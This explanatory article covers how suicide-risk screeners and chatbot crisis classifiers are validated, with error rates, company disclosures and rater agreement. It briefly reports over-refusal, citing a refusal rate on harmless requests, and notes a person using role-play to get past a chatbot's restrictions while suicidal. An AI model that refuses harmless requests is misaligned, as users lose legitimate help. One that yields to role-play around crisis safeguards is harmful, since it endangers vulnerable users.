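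Those percentages concern behaviour. For suicidal thoughts, the developers reported that the scale's scores correlated with those of other scales at 0.69 among the emergency patients and 0.36 among the adolescents in the drug trial, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A correlation doesn't show how many people with suicidal thoughts the scale misses. Colorado's draft calls for tested sensitivity and specificity in measuring suicidal ideation or self-harm, but the founding study of the draft's first example gives those figures only for behaviour.

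A letter in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, *Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, called the 2011 study an important first step. It added that the scale's results are valid only if researchers also show that the scale is valid in the other populations where it is now used.

### Why SAFE-T is not a test

In the Suicide Assessment Five-step Evaluation and Triage (SAFE-T), the clinician judges the patient's level of risk. Two clinicians can both use it correctly with the same patient and reach different conclusions.

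Veterans Affairs uses a test followed by a framework. A veteran who screens positive on the C-SSRS must receive a fuller evaluation on the same day or within 24 hours, depending on the clinic. The evaluation form lists topics, such as how long the suicidal thoughts last, but it isn't a script, and practitioners draw on what they know about the veteran.

Researchers could measure how often clinicians who use such a framework agree with each other, or whether their judgments match what happens later. The results would depend as much on those clinicians as on the framework, so they wouldn't show that software covering the same topics works.

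### Predicting what people do later

Patients who report suicidal thoughts are much more likely to attempt suicide than patients who don't. Simon and colleagues studied outpatients in Seattle who answered item 9 of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm (Psychiatric News, 2013). Over the next year, 0.4% of those who answered "not at all" attempted suicide, compared with 4% of those who answered "nearly every day". The risk rose over several days and kept growing for several months.

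A tenfold difference in risk still predicts individual outcomes poorly, since 96% of the highest-risk group did not attempt suicide. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *PHQ-9 and Suicide Prevention* reports that the 13% of patients who had thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days accounted for 54% of the suicides. The other 46% were among patients who reported such thoughts on fewer days or not at all.

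The table below gives results from four sources. The figures for item 9 come from *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk*, a 2017 systematic review. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) followed adults who had answered the C-SSRS screener. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* (Brent, Horowitz and colleagues, 2023) followed patients from 15 emergency departments who had answered the ASQ. The last row comes from *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which pooled studies of software that makes predictions mainly from health records.

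| Method | People followed | Outcome | Sensitivity (95% CI) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 item 9 | 84,418 patients with depression or anxiety | suicide | 80% (66–91) | 70% |
| C-SSRS screener | 92,643 adult emergency patients | suicide within 30 days | 18% (0–41) | 99% |
| C-SSRS screener | the same patients | emergency visit for self-harm within 30 days | 53% (42–64) | 97% |
| ASQ | 2,740 adolescent emergency patients | suicide attempt within 3 months | 95% (92–98) | 59% |
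| Machine learning | 12 cohort results | suicide | 45% (35–55) | 95% |

Much of the variation in these figures comes from how many people each method flags, so they should not be read as a ranking. The ASQ flagged 44% of the adolescents and item 9 about 30% of the patients, while the C-SSRS screener flagged roughly 1% to 3%. The outcomes also differ, since Brent and colleagues counted suicide attempts that adolescents or their parents reported in an interview, whereas the 18% for the C-SSRS screener refers to deaths. Only 11 patients died by suicide in that month, and the screener had flagged two of them.

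No row in the table combines high sensitivity with few false alarms. The ASQ has the highest sensitivity, but only 13% of the adolescents it flagged attempted suicide within three months, in a group where 40% had come to hospital with psychiatric symptoms. In the 2017 review, a rule called ReACT, for patients who arrive after self-harm, flagged 90% of those who later died by suicide and 83% of those who did not. The review judged that every scale it rated for predicting suicide fell short of its benchmark, or probably did.

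The choice of statistic can make the same data look strong or weak. Columbia University's *Columbia Screen Robustly Predicts Death by Suicide in Swedish ER's* summarises a study of 18,684 patients at Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department. Patients who had suicidal thoughts with at least a method in mind had almost four times the odds of dying by suicide within a month, so the word "predicts" is fair. But 14 of the 30 patients who died by suicide in that month had scored below that level. About a quarter of all patients scored at or above it, and fewer than 1 in 250 of them died by suicide within the month.

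Treatment may make a screener look worse than it is. About half of the Stockholm patients with high scores went straight into hospital, and if that saved lives, some correct warnings would look like false alarms. The American study of the C-SSRS screener gives this explanation little support, because neither hospital admission nor psychiatric care in the emergency department lowered the risk of suicide there. But the study had too few deaths to rule the explanation out. Treatment also can't explain the misses, since most patients who died had screened negative and received no psychiatric care in the emergency department.

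Software that draws on far more information has not done better. Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. In cohort studies, which include a whole group of patients, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Sensitivity for self-harm was 46% in these studies but 82% in case-control studies, which compare people known to have harmed themselves with a selected control group. The way researchers choose their test cases can therefore nearly double the apparent sensitivity. Only three of the studies had a low risk of bias.

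Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are no better than the older scales and too inaccurate either to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment. In the studies they pooled, the suicide rate was 0.7%, and they estimate that at this rate 6% of the people flagged would die by suicide. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, an algorithm with similar accuracy would be right about one in every 1,000 people it flagged.

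Chat logs contain things that health records don't, such as what someone wrote last night, so a classifier might predict better than these algorithms. A company that claims this would need a follow-up study of its own users, because the research on health records doesn't support the claim. The rarity of suicide would be just as much of an obstacle.

### Guidelines and the case for screening anyway

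England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service, advises against using risk scales to predict suicide. Spittal and colleagues want hospitals to assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm, without first sorting them into high and low risk. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends screening everyone over 12 in behavioural health services, but the US Preventive Services Task Force does not recommend screening in primary care, as Spittal and colleagues note.

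Defenders of screening reply that it is meant to start a conversation and should not be judged as a forecast. The ASQ procedure fits that description. After a positive result, staff ask whether the patient is having thoughts of suicide right now. A patient who says yes gets a full mental health evaluation at once, and one who says no gets a brief safety assessment to determine whether a full evaluation is needed. A false alarm therefore leads to a short talk with a clinician, which a teenager who wishes to be dead may need whether or not she would ever have attempted suicide.

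This answers complaints about false alarms well, but complaints about misses less well. When a patient answers no to all four questions, screening ends and NIMH requires no further step, so the conversation never starts unless a clinician overrules the result. Uebelacker and colleagues therefore advise doctors to ask further when a patient denies suicidal thoughts on item 9 but has other risk factors.

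The defence also depends on someone being there to have the conversation. A hospital has staff for it, but after most chatbot flags the user gets a helpline number and decides alone whether to call. (A later section covers whether that helps.) So the defence is strongest for a classifier when a reviewer or the chatbot itself follows up on the flag.

### What carries over to a classifier

A company can borrow these tools' definitions. The five levels of the C-SSRS give reviewers a common way to rate how serious a statement is, and the ASQ's questions show which thoughts clinicians consider worth asking about. The tools' accuracy figures don't apply to a chatbot's classifier, because they describe what happens when someone asks a person a question and records the answer.

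An unprompted conversation adds two steps, because the user has to write something that reveals the risk state and the software has to recognise it. Suppose that 100 users would answer yes to an ASQ question, that 40 of them write anything about it to the chatbot, and that the classifier recognises 36 of those. Reviewers who checked the transcripts would find a sensitivity of 90%, but the classifier would have recognised only 36% of the users who would have said yes if asked. A company is least likely to know the share of users who disclose anything.

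Evidence from medicine suggests that the share of at-risk users who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts could be low. NIMH notes that patients at high risk often come to hospital with only physical complaints and seldom mention suicidal thoughts unless asked directly. Uebelacker and colleagues cite a finding that only 22% of people who died by suicide had told any physician about suicidal thoughts or intent in the four weeks before their death. People may tell chatbots more than they tell doctors, as Sophie Rottenberg did, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many do.

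A classifier also has no counterpart to the ASQ's rule about refusals, because nobody has asked the user anything.

Researchers who infer risk from language have validated their software separately. *Integration and Validation of a Natural Language Processing Machine Learning Suicide Risk* describes a model that estimates risk from what patients say in open-ended interviews. Its developers had data from two earlier studies but tested the model again in an emergency department, where patients also answered the C-SSRS screener. The model had an easier task than a chatbot's classifier because an interviewer had invited the patients to talk. If its developers didn't treat evidence for the C-SSRS as evidence for their model, a chatbot company has even less reason to treat it as evidence for its classifier.

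### A chatbot that asks the questions

A company could avoid much of this problem by having the chatbot ask users the validated questions. Areias and colleagues' system already instructs the chatbot to ask when signals are ambiguous, but that instruction is looser than one to read out the ASQ.

The best evidence for this approach comes from computerised questionnaires. The results in the study by Brent and colleagues come from adolescents who answered the ASQ on a tablet. *Comparison of Electronic Screening for Suicidal Risk* (2015) compared computer versions of item 9 and the C-SSRS with clinicians' assessments in a psychiatric clinic. Software can therefore ask these questions, at least where patients know they are in a hospital or clinic and that staff may see the answers.

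Brent and colleagues also tested a questionnaire called CASSY, in which software picks each question based on earlier answers. It asks each adolescent about 11 of 72 possible questions. It ranked adolescents by risk better than the ASQ did, but its developers had to build it with one group of patients and validate it with another. A threshold that had given a specificity of 80% in the first group gave only 72.5% in the second, a drop that testing only the first group would have missed. A chatbot that rewords the ASQ to suit the conversation also changes the test, and its possible wordings are harder to list than CASSY's 72 fixed questions.

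Who gets the questions matters just as much. If the classifier decides when the chatbot should ask, the questions can remove false alarms but can't recover the people the classifier missed. The invented classifier from the error table flagged 80 true cases and 198 false ones. If each flag led to the ASQ, and the ASQ worked as well as it did in its development study, about 78 true cases and 25 false ones would remain:

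| | True cases found | False alarms | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 80 | 198 | 80% | 29% |
| Classifier, then ASQ | 78 | 25 | 78% | 76% |

The improvement in PPV would probably be smaller in practice. The calculation assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated, but a user whose dark jokes the classifier wrongly flags may also joke when answering the questions. The 20 people the classifier missed would not be asked the questions.

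Asking every user would reach those 20. But the ASQ has a specificity of about 88%, so roughly 12 of every 100 users without elevated risk would also screen positive, and many people who came for help with a spreadsheet would find the questions strange. A company could instead ask a random sample of users. This would find few people in danger, but it would show how many of the users who answered yes had not been flagged by the classifier.

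Chat replies are also harder to classify than a patient's tap on yes or no on a tablet, because a user might write "lol not today" or change the subject. The ASQ counts a refusal to answer as a positive result, so the company needs a rule for users who ignore the question or close the app. It also needs someone to act on a yes. Hospital staff keep a patient with current suicidal thoughts in sight until a clinician has seen them, which a chatbot cannot do.

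## How developers test safety classifiers and what they publish

Developers of safety classifiers usually start with texts, whereas researchers who validate a screening questionnaire start with people and find out which of them have suicidal thoughts. The developers collect examples, have someone label each one as a case or not a case, build the classifier with some of them and hold back the rest for testing. Only results on the held-back examples count as evidence, for the same reason that the ASQ needed testing on new patients. A language model that works from written instructions also needs testing on held-back examples, because its developers rewrite the instructions after looking at its mistakes.

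Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter made by Verily, a health technology company that employed all but one of the researchers. Language models wrote 1,800 messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, psychosis or abuse, and two clinicians labelled every message. The filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. Nelson and colleagues then tried it on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from Aegis 2.0, the public set of human-written prompts that Areias and colleagues also used. Sensitivity was about the same (98.2%), but specificity fell to 85.9%.

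The choice of non-cases probably explains much of that drop. The non-cases in the first set were messages about topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results, which are hard to mistake for a crisis. Non-cases that resemble cases are harder to classify. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that flagged about 23% of the posts labeled safe in a Reddit sample, many of them from forums for depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. Some of those flags may have been right, since the researchers labeled each post by the name of its forum.

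A classifier's measured sensitivity depends on the test set. Nelson and colleagues also ran OpenAI's free moderation software on both of their sets, and its sensitivity was 42% on the simulated messages and 88% on Aegis 2.0. Part of the gap arises because the simulated set covers problems, such as neglect, that the software was not built to detect, but even on the simulated messages about suicide it caught only 68%.

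### F1 and the area under the curve

Machine-learning papers often sum up a test in one number. The F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. It doesn't count the non-cases that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged.

The invented classifier from the error table has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The table below compares its results on a test set with 50% true cases to those on the original 10,000 conversations, of which 1% are true cases.

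| | Half-positive test set | Conversations in use |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 of 200 | 100 of 10,000 |
| True cases flagged | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 2 | 198 |
| PPV | 98% | 29% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Someone who read only the test results would expect nearly every flag to be right, but the company's reviewers, using the same classifier, would find that seven in ten flags were false alarms.

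Half of the Aegis messages used to test the Verily filter were true cases, and 87.5% of the filter's flags were right. Nelson and colleagues calculated that if only one message in 200 were a true case, 3.4% of the flags would be right, and they concluded that people would have to check the flags.

A half-positive test can also exaggerate the difference between two filters. On the simulated messages, the Verily filter's F1 works out at 0.99 and that of OpenAI's software at 0.59. At a base rate of 0.5%, the PPVs that Nelson and colleagues projected imply 0.55 and 0.52. OpenAI's software misses far more cases, but it raised only one false alarm in 900 messages, against seven for the Verily filter. (With so few false alarms, both projections are very uncertain.)

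An F1 score is also easier to interpret alongside the score a classifier with no skill would get. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested OpenAI's moderation software on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. Its F1 for separating the more severe posts from the less severe was 0.86. But 65% of the posts were in the more severe group, so software that called every post severe would have scored 0.79. For sorting posts into four levels of severity, the average F1 across the levels was only 0.395. Krishnan and colleagues warn against using their mix of posts to predict how often flags would be correct in actual use.

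The area under the curve (AUC) measures a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds instead of at one. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of non-cases flagged at each threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing classifiers but doesn't measure how many flags will be false alarms. The three thresholds given earlier for the invented classifier imply an AUC of about 0.96. More than nine-tenths of that area comes from thresholds few providers would want to use, where the classifier would flag over 10% of non-cases and more than 90% of its flags would be wrong.

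### OpenAI's October 2025 report

The best-known chatbot companies publish much less than this about the systems they run on their own users. The most detailed disclosure is OpenAI's October 2025 report, the source of the 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also estimates in it that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The report's other main figures are compliance rates, the share of ChatGPT's replies that follow OpenAI's guidelines. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found the new model compliant 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to bring out bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so the 9% failure rate is not an estimate of how often suicidal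 users get a bad answer. Clinicians also graded some replies, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI estimates that non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in live traffic. Although this figure measures replies, it depends on detection, because it covers only the conversations that OpenAI identifies as involving these topics. If the conversations it misses are mostly subtle, ChatGPT may handle them worse than the ones it finds.

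OpenAI says that rare events are hard to measure, that small differences in method can have a large effect on its numbers, and that its estimates may change materially. In a footnote, it explains that the system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

The footnote doesn't give the sensitivity or PPV that OpenAI accepted, so readers can't tell how far off the 0.15% might be. If that figure is simply the share of users that the software flagged, the true share would be about 0.06% with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, or about 0.28% with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.99%. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but the report doesn't mention a correction.

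### Later posts and other companies

In February 2026, OpenAI promised new evaluations that simulate long conversations in *An update on our mental health-related work*. It published results in May in the post that introduced safety summaries, reporting that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations. It didn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of replies, or from 60% to 90%.

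The same post reports that the safety summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. These scores cover only summaries that the software wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one when it should have.

Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for chats in which a teenager refers clearly, even if subtly, to hurting themselves. Staff review every flagged chat, and if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, they alert the parents. OpenAI likewise has people review each case before it notifies a trusted contact. Both companies could therefore calculate the share of flags that their reviewers confirm. This would be a PPV with the reviewers as the reference standard, and it would not account for missed cases. Publishing it would take almost no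 effort, but neither post includes it.

Meta reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year for posts on its social networks. Like California's count of crisis referrals, this figure doesn't show how many of the referrals were right.

In its published protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic calls its approach "evidence-based" and says it regularly evaluates its detection systems. For details, it refers readers to its December 2025 post, which reports scores for Claude's replies but not for the classifier that triggers the crisis banner. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of simulated longer conversations, and in 91% of cases where it had to take over a real conversation from an older model. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai, so the scores don't fully reflect how Claude behaves there.

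Of the large companies, Google has published the least. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announces that Google's chatbot Gemini will show a one-touch link to a crisis hotline when it recognises a potential crisis, and keep it visible for the rest of the conversation. The update gives no figures on how often Gemini recognises a potential crisis. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* quotes the bioethicist Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who wants proof that developers use clinically validated guidelines and asks who decides when the crisis message appears.

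Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, announced in December 2024 that it would refer users to a suicide lifeline when it detected content about suicide or self-harm. Inquirer's *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) lists the new features without any accuracy figures. When journalists at Futurism tested the service with a suicide role-play, the lifeline pop-up appeared only once, although they kept using urgent language and insisted that the danger was real. One conversation can't establish an error rate, and the service might have paused the pop-up deliberately, as Claude.ai does. Outsiders can't tell a missed detection from a design choice unless the company publishes its rule for showing the pop-up.

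The table shows what these disclosures state about detection, leaving out scores for replies. The Verily filter is included for comparison.

| | Unit of analysis | Reference standard | Sensitivity | PPV | Threshold | Languages | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | user per week; message | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| OpenAI, safety summaries | one or several conversations | no | no | no | no | no | no |
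| OpenAI, trusted contact | no | reviewers, flagged cases only | no | no | in words only | no | no |
| Anthropic | conversation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Google | conversation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Meta | conversation | reviewers, flagged chats only | no | no | in words only | no | no |
| Character.AI | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Nelson and colleagues | message | two clinicians | yes | yes | no | English | yes |

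Even the entries for the unit of analysis credit Anthropic, Google and Meta with more than they state. All three mention conversations when they describe what their software does, but they don't state that they count errors by conversation.

### Scores for replies and scores for detection

Axios' *Study* (2026) covers a study by the non-profit Transluce, which scored how dozens of AI models behaved in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and similar requests when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that", even though the article's headline is about chatbots "getting better at identifying suicide risk".

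Research papers can also blur the difference between detecting risk and responding to it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, and could judge detection only from the chatbots' replies. Such a test would overestimate detection by a chatbot that gave every unhappy user a helpline number, and underestimate it in one that detected the risk but replied clumsily.

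Many tests of replies also contain few or no harmless conversations, so they can't measure false alarms. Anthropic's tests do include harmless requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of them. This is the closest figure to a false-alarm rate in any of the company disclosures, but it counts only refusals, not how often the crisis banner appeared on harmless requests.

### An error rate disclosed and allowed for

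Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, show how to publish results from a classifier that makes many mistakes. They analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model sorted the conversations by whether the user was mainly asking for information, handing over a task, or expressing feelings and reflections. Identifying expression poses a problem similar to identifying risk, because users often disclose personal trouble while asking for something else.

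To check the classifier, one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations without seeing its output. The classifier's overall accuracy was 81%. For expressive conversations, its sensitivity was 0.78 but its PPV was only 0.35, so about two out of three conversations that it called expressive were not. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report these figures in the paper and treat their estimate of expressive use, roughly a fifth of conversations in each country, as an upper bound.

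Because the paper gives both error rates, readers can estimate the true share by multiplying the flagged share by the PPV and dividing by the sensitivity, which reduces 20% to about 9%. The estimate is rough because the sample was small, only one person labelled it, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the two rates. Readers can't make even a rough correction like this to OpenAI's 0.15%.

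The study also shows why a company should state which languages it has tested. In India, 89% of the conversations in which users handed over a task were in English, compared with 69% of those in which users wrote about how they felt. Results from English alone would leave out many of the latter.

A chatbot company would have to label far more than 194 texts. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 194 messages would most likely contain none.

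### Reasons for withholding the figures

None of the company posts explains why it leaves out error rates. Saltz and Leibowicz consulted people at leading AI companies and elsewhere before a workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI. They report in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) that legal sensitivity, competition and privacy limit what companies share. A company could also worry that users would exploit the details to avoid detection.

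Privacy is a good reason not to publish conversations, but a sensitivity figure reveals nothing about any individual, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella released the label for each conversation but not the text, because years of someone's chats can identify them even without a name. Privacy matters more when the figure is being measured, because somebody has to read unflagged conversations. A company that has decided against that could still disclose its decision.

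The worry about evasion is strongest for a list of the phrases and slang that a classifier misses, which a teenager who doesn't want her parents alerted could use. Knowing that the overall sensitivity is 80% wouldn't help her choose her words, and neither would knowing that the threshold is 0.5 unless she could see the scores. Where a flag brings up a banner, users can already learn what triggers it by trying different wordings. People also get around safeguards without published figures. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who used role-play to get past a chatbot's restrictions while he was suicidal.

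Developers can publish some details without much risk. Stamatis and colleagues printed the instructions they gave their LLM judge, including a warning that false positives are deeply harmful. Users never interact with that judge, so its instructions are less useful for evasion than a live classifier's would be. For a live system, a company could publish overall error rates and show the breakdown by type of wording only to auditors.

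Legal risk is probably a stronger motive than either. OpenAI's February 2026 post mentions that a court had combined mental-health cases against the company into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. A published sensitivity of 80% would let them tell a jury that the company knew its software missed one case in five. That would harm the company, but users and regulators gain nothing from its silence. The legal risk also puts companies that measure at a disadvantage, because a company that has never counted its misses has no such figure to disclose.

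OpenAI warns that its tools change over time and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. This is a reason to give each figure a date, a version and a confidence interval.

Competition is the weakest reason for not publishing error rates, since a company can report them without revealing how its classifier works. A company may still hesitate to go first if its error rate would look bad while its competitors publish nothing. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own criteria. They wanted shared benchmarks and suggested that a trusted third party could hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. That third party could also run every company's classifier on the same conversations and publish only the error rates.

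## What the labels stand for

A third party that ran every company's classifier on the same conversations would still need someone to decide which conversations are true cases. There are four main ways to decide, and each supports a different claim:

| Reference standard | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit wording in the text | the classifier recognises plain statements of risk | leaves out hints and coded language |
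| A clinician's reading of the transcript | the classifier recognises what a clinician would see as risk | the clinician may be wrong about the writer |
| The user's answers to a validated interview | the classifier identifies people who are in the risk state now | covers only users who agree to answer, and some will hide their thoughts |
| Later behaviour | the classifier predicts suicide attempts or deaths | most people with suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide |

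OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users counts people whose conversations contain "explicit indicators" of suicidal planning or intent, so it depends on wording. Raters can apply such a rule consistently, but software that only searched for a list of phrases might also match their labels well.

To apply the interview standard, a company could ask a sample of users the C-SSRS questions soon after a conversation. Later behaviour is the wrong standard for a classifier meant to detect suicidal ideation, because flagging someone who thought about suicide for months without attempting it would count as a false alarm.

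Labels also differ in whether they describe the text or its author. Krishnan and colleagues point out that labels in some datasets measure how harmful a post is to publish, while labels in others measure how much danger its author is in. They add that researchers call both "suicide content detection". A detached list of methods is harmful to publish even if its author is well. "I'm just tired of being here" does little harm to readers but is a reason to worry about the author. Good results on labels made for content moderation are therefore weak evidence that a classifier finds people at risk.

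### What a reader can see

A classifier trained on clinicians' readings learns how risky a text looks to a reader, which may differ from how the writer feels. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* gives a rough idea of the gap. The study used 90 simulated conversations to test VERA-MH, a set of rules and software for scoring how safely chatbots respond to suicide risk. Each simulated user had a script that set the level of suicide risk, and clinicians rated that level from the transcript alone.

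The clinicians' ratings matched the script 72% of the time. Of the 59 mismatches, 53 were below the scripted risk level, which is about a quarter of all ratings. Some of the simulated users may never have expressed the risk they were given. But real users may also leave out how bad things are, and someone reading the transcript can't tell what they left out.

A classifier trained on such ratings would learn to underrate the same users' risk, and a test using labels from the same clinicians would count those errors as correct.

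Clinicians' readings are an even worse substitute for later behaviour. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance.

### Raw agreement and kappa

If two clinicians label the same conversation differently, at least one of them is wrong, so companies should measure how often clinicians disagree. OpenAI reports agreement of 71% to 77%. This is raw agreement, the share of ratings on which two people gave the same answer. They were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were at risk.

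Raw agreement can be high by chance. Two raters who each call 99% of conversations safe, at random, will agree about 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave their usual share of yes and no answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the clinicians in OpenAI's study called half of the replies desirable, 71% to 77% agreement would give a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54. If they called 80% desirable, kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI doesn't publish that share, so readers can't tell which range is closer.

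Kappa can be low for rare labels even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two clinicians each recognise 90% of true cases and wrongly label 1% of non-cases, and that their errors are unrelated. Their skill is the same in both columns below:

| | Half of conversations are true cases | 1% are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.42 |

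Statisticians call this a paradox, and some consider kappa too harsh. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports the criticism that kappa assumes raters are always guessing and so underestimates their agreement on rare categories. Other statistics, such as AC1, can give higher scores. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of raters who assessed patients for dependent personality disorder had a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89.

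For a risk classifier, though, the low kappa is a useful warning. In 10,000 conversations with a base rate of 1%, each of the invented clinicians would label 189 as cases, but they would agree on only 82 of those. The 98% raw agreement comes almost entirely from conversations that nobody would think risky. A high AC1 has the same problem, because two raters can get one without agreeing on a single true case. The most informative thing a company could publish is a table of how many conversations both raters labelled as cases, how many only one did, and how many neither did.

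### How well clinicians agree in practice

Published measures of agreement between raters range from excellent to barely better than chance. In the VERA-MH study, three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it recognised possible risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two raters, was 0.77. All three gave the same rating 75% of the time. But the most common disagreement between two clinicians was one rating the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and the other rating it as potentially harmful.

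Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of potential harm. Despite a 90-minute session to align their standards, their overall agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.15. Disagreement about replies to suicidal users was among the highest in the study.

Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for how clearly they conveyed the chatbot's limits, including almost all of those that a colleague gave a 4. She explained in an interview that she gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The average of their scores would not match either rater's judgment.

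The form that raters fill in probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. VERA-MH's clinicians answered 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. They also all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Specific rules and shared training make raters more consistent even when the rules are wrong. If the form requires raters to ignore dark jokes, for example, they will all miss a suicidal person who makes one, and they will still agree perfectly.

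Fewer studies measure agreement about the risk in what a user writes. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists rated the severity of 94 items. They chose the same level for 59 (63%) and were within one level for 89. Krishnan and colleagues had one psychiatrist label 516 Reddit posts, and two others independently relabelled 20 of them. Agreement was very high on those 20, but the other 496 labels depend on one person's judgment.

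| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | whether a reply was desirable | 71–77% raw |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | safety of the chatbot's behaviour | alpha 0.77 |
| Jafari and colleagues | quality and potential harm of replies | alpha 0.15 |
| Lyu and colleagues | severity of the user's state | weighted kappa 0.68 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | severity of the author's risk | weighted kappa 0.94–0.96, on 20 posts |

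Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical, so it is usually higher than plain kappa. For Lyu and colleagues' severity ratings, plain kappa was 0.51.

Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they meet in person. Jafari and colleagues note that in field trials of the current US manual of psychiatric diagnosis, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder. A company can't expect clinicians to do much better with a transcript.

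### Proxy labels

Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers who study social media often take labels from something users have already done. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies that tried to detect conditions such as depression and suicidality. Human raters supplied labels in 27 studies. Another 25 based labels on whether users belonged to a community, such as by posting in a forum about suicide, or had a link to an account, and 17 used people's own statements about their condition. Only 14 gave people a screening questionnaire. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that none of the studies discussed which kind of label was appropriate.

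Labels for non-cases can be just as doubtful. In 22 of the studies, researchers labeled people healthy if they had not disclosed a condition. Anyone who is ill but has not said so is then mislabeled, and the software learns to treat not disclosing a condition as a sign of health.

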